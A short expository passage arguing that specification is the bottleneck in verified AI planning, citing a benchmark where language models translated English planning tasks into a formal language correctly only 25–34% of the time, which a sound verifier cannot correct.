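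Some researchers consider specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated planning tasks from English into a formal language, and only 25–34% of the translations had the right meaning. A sound verifier can't correct a mistranslation, because it checks the plan against whatever specification it receives.
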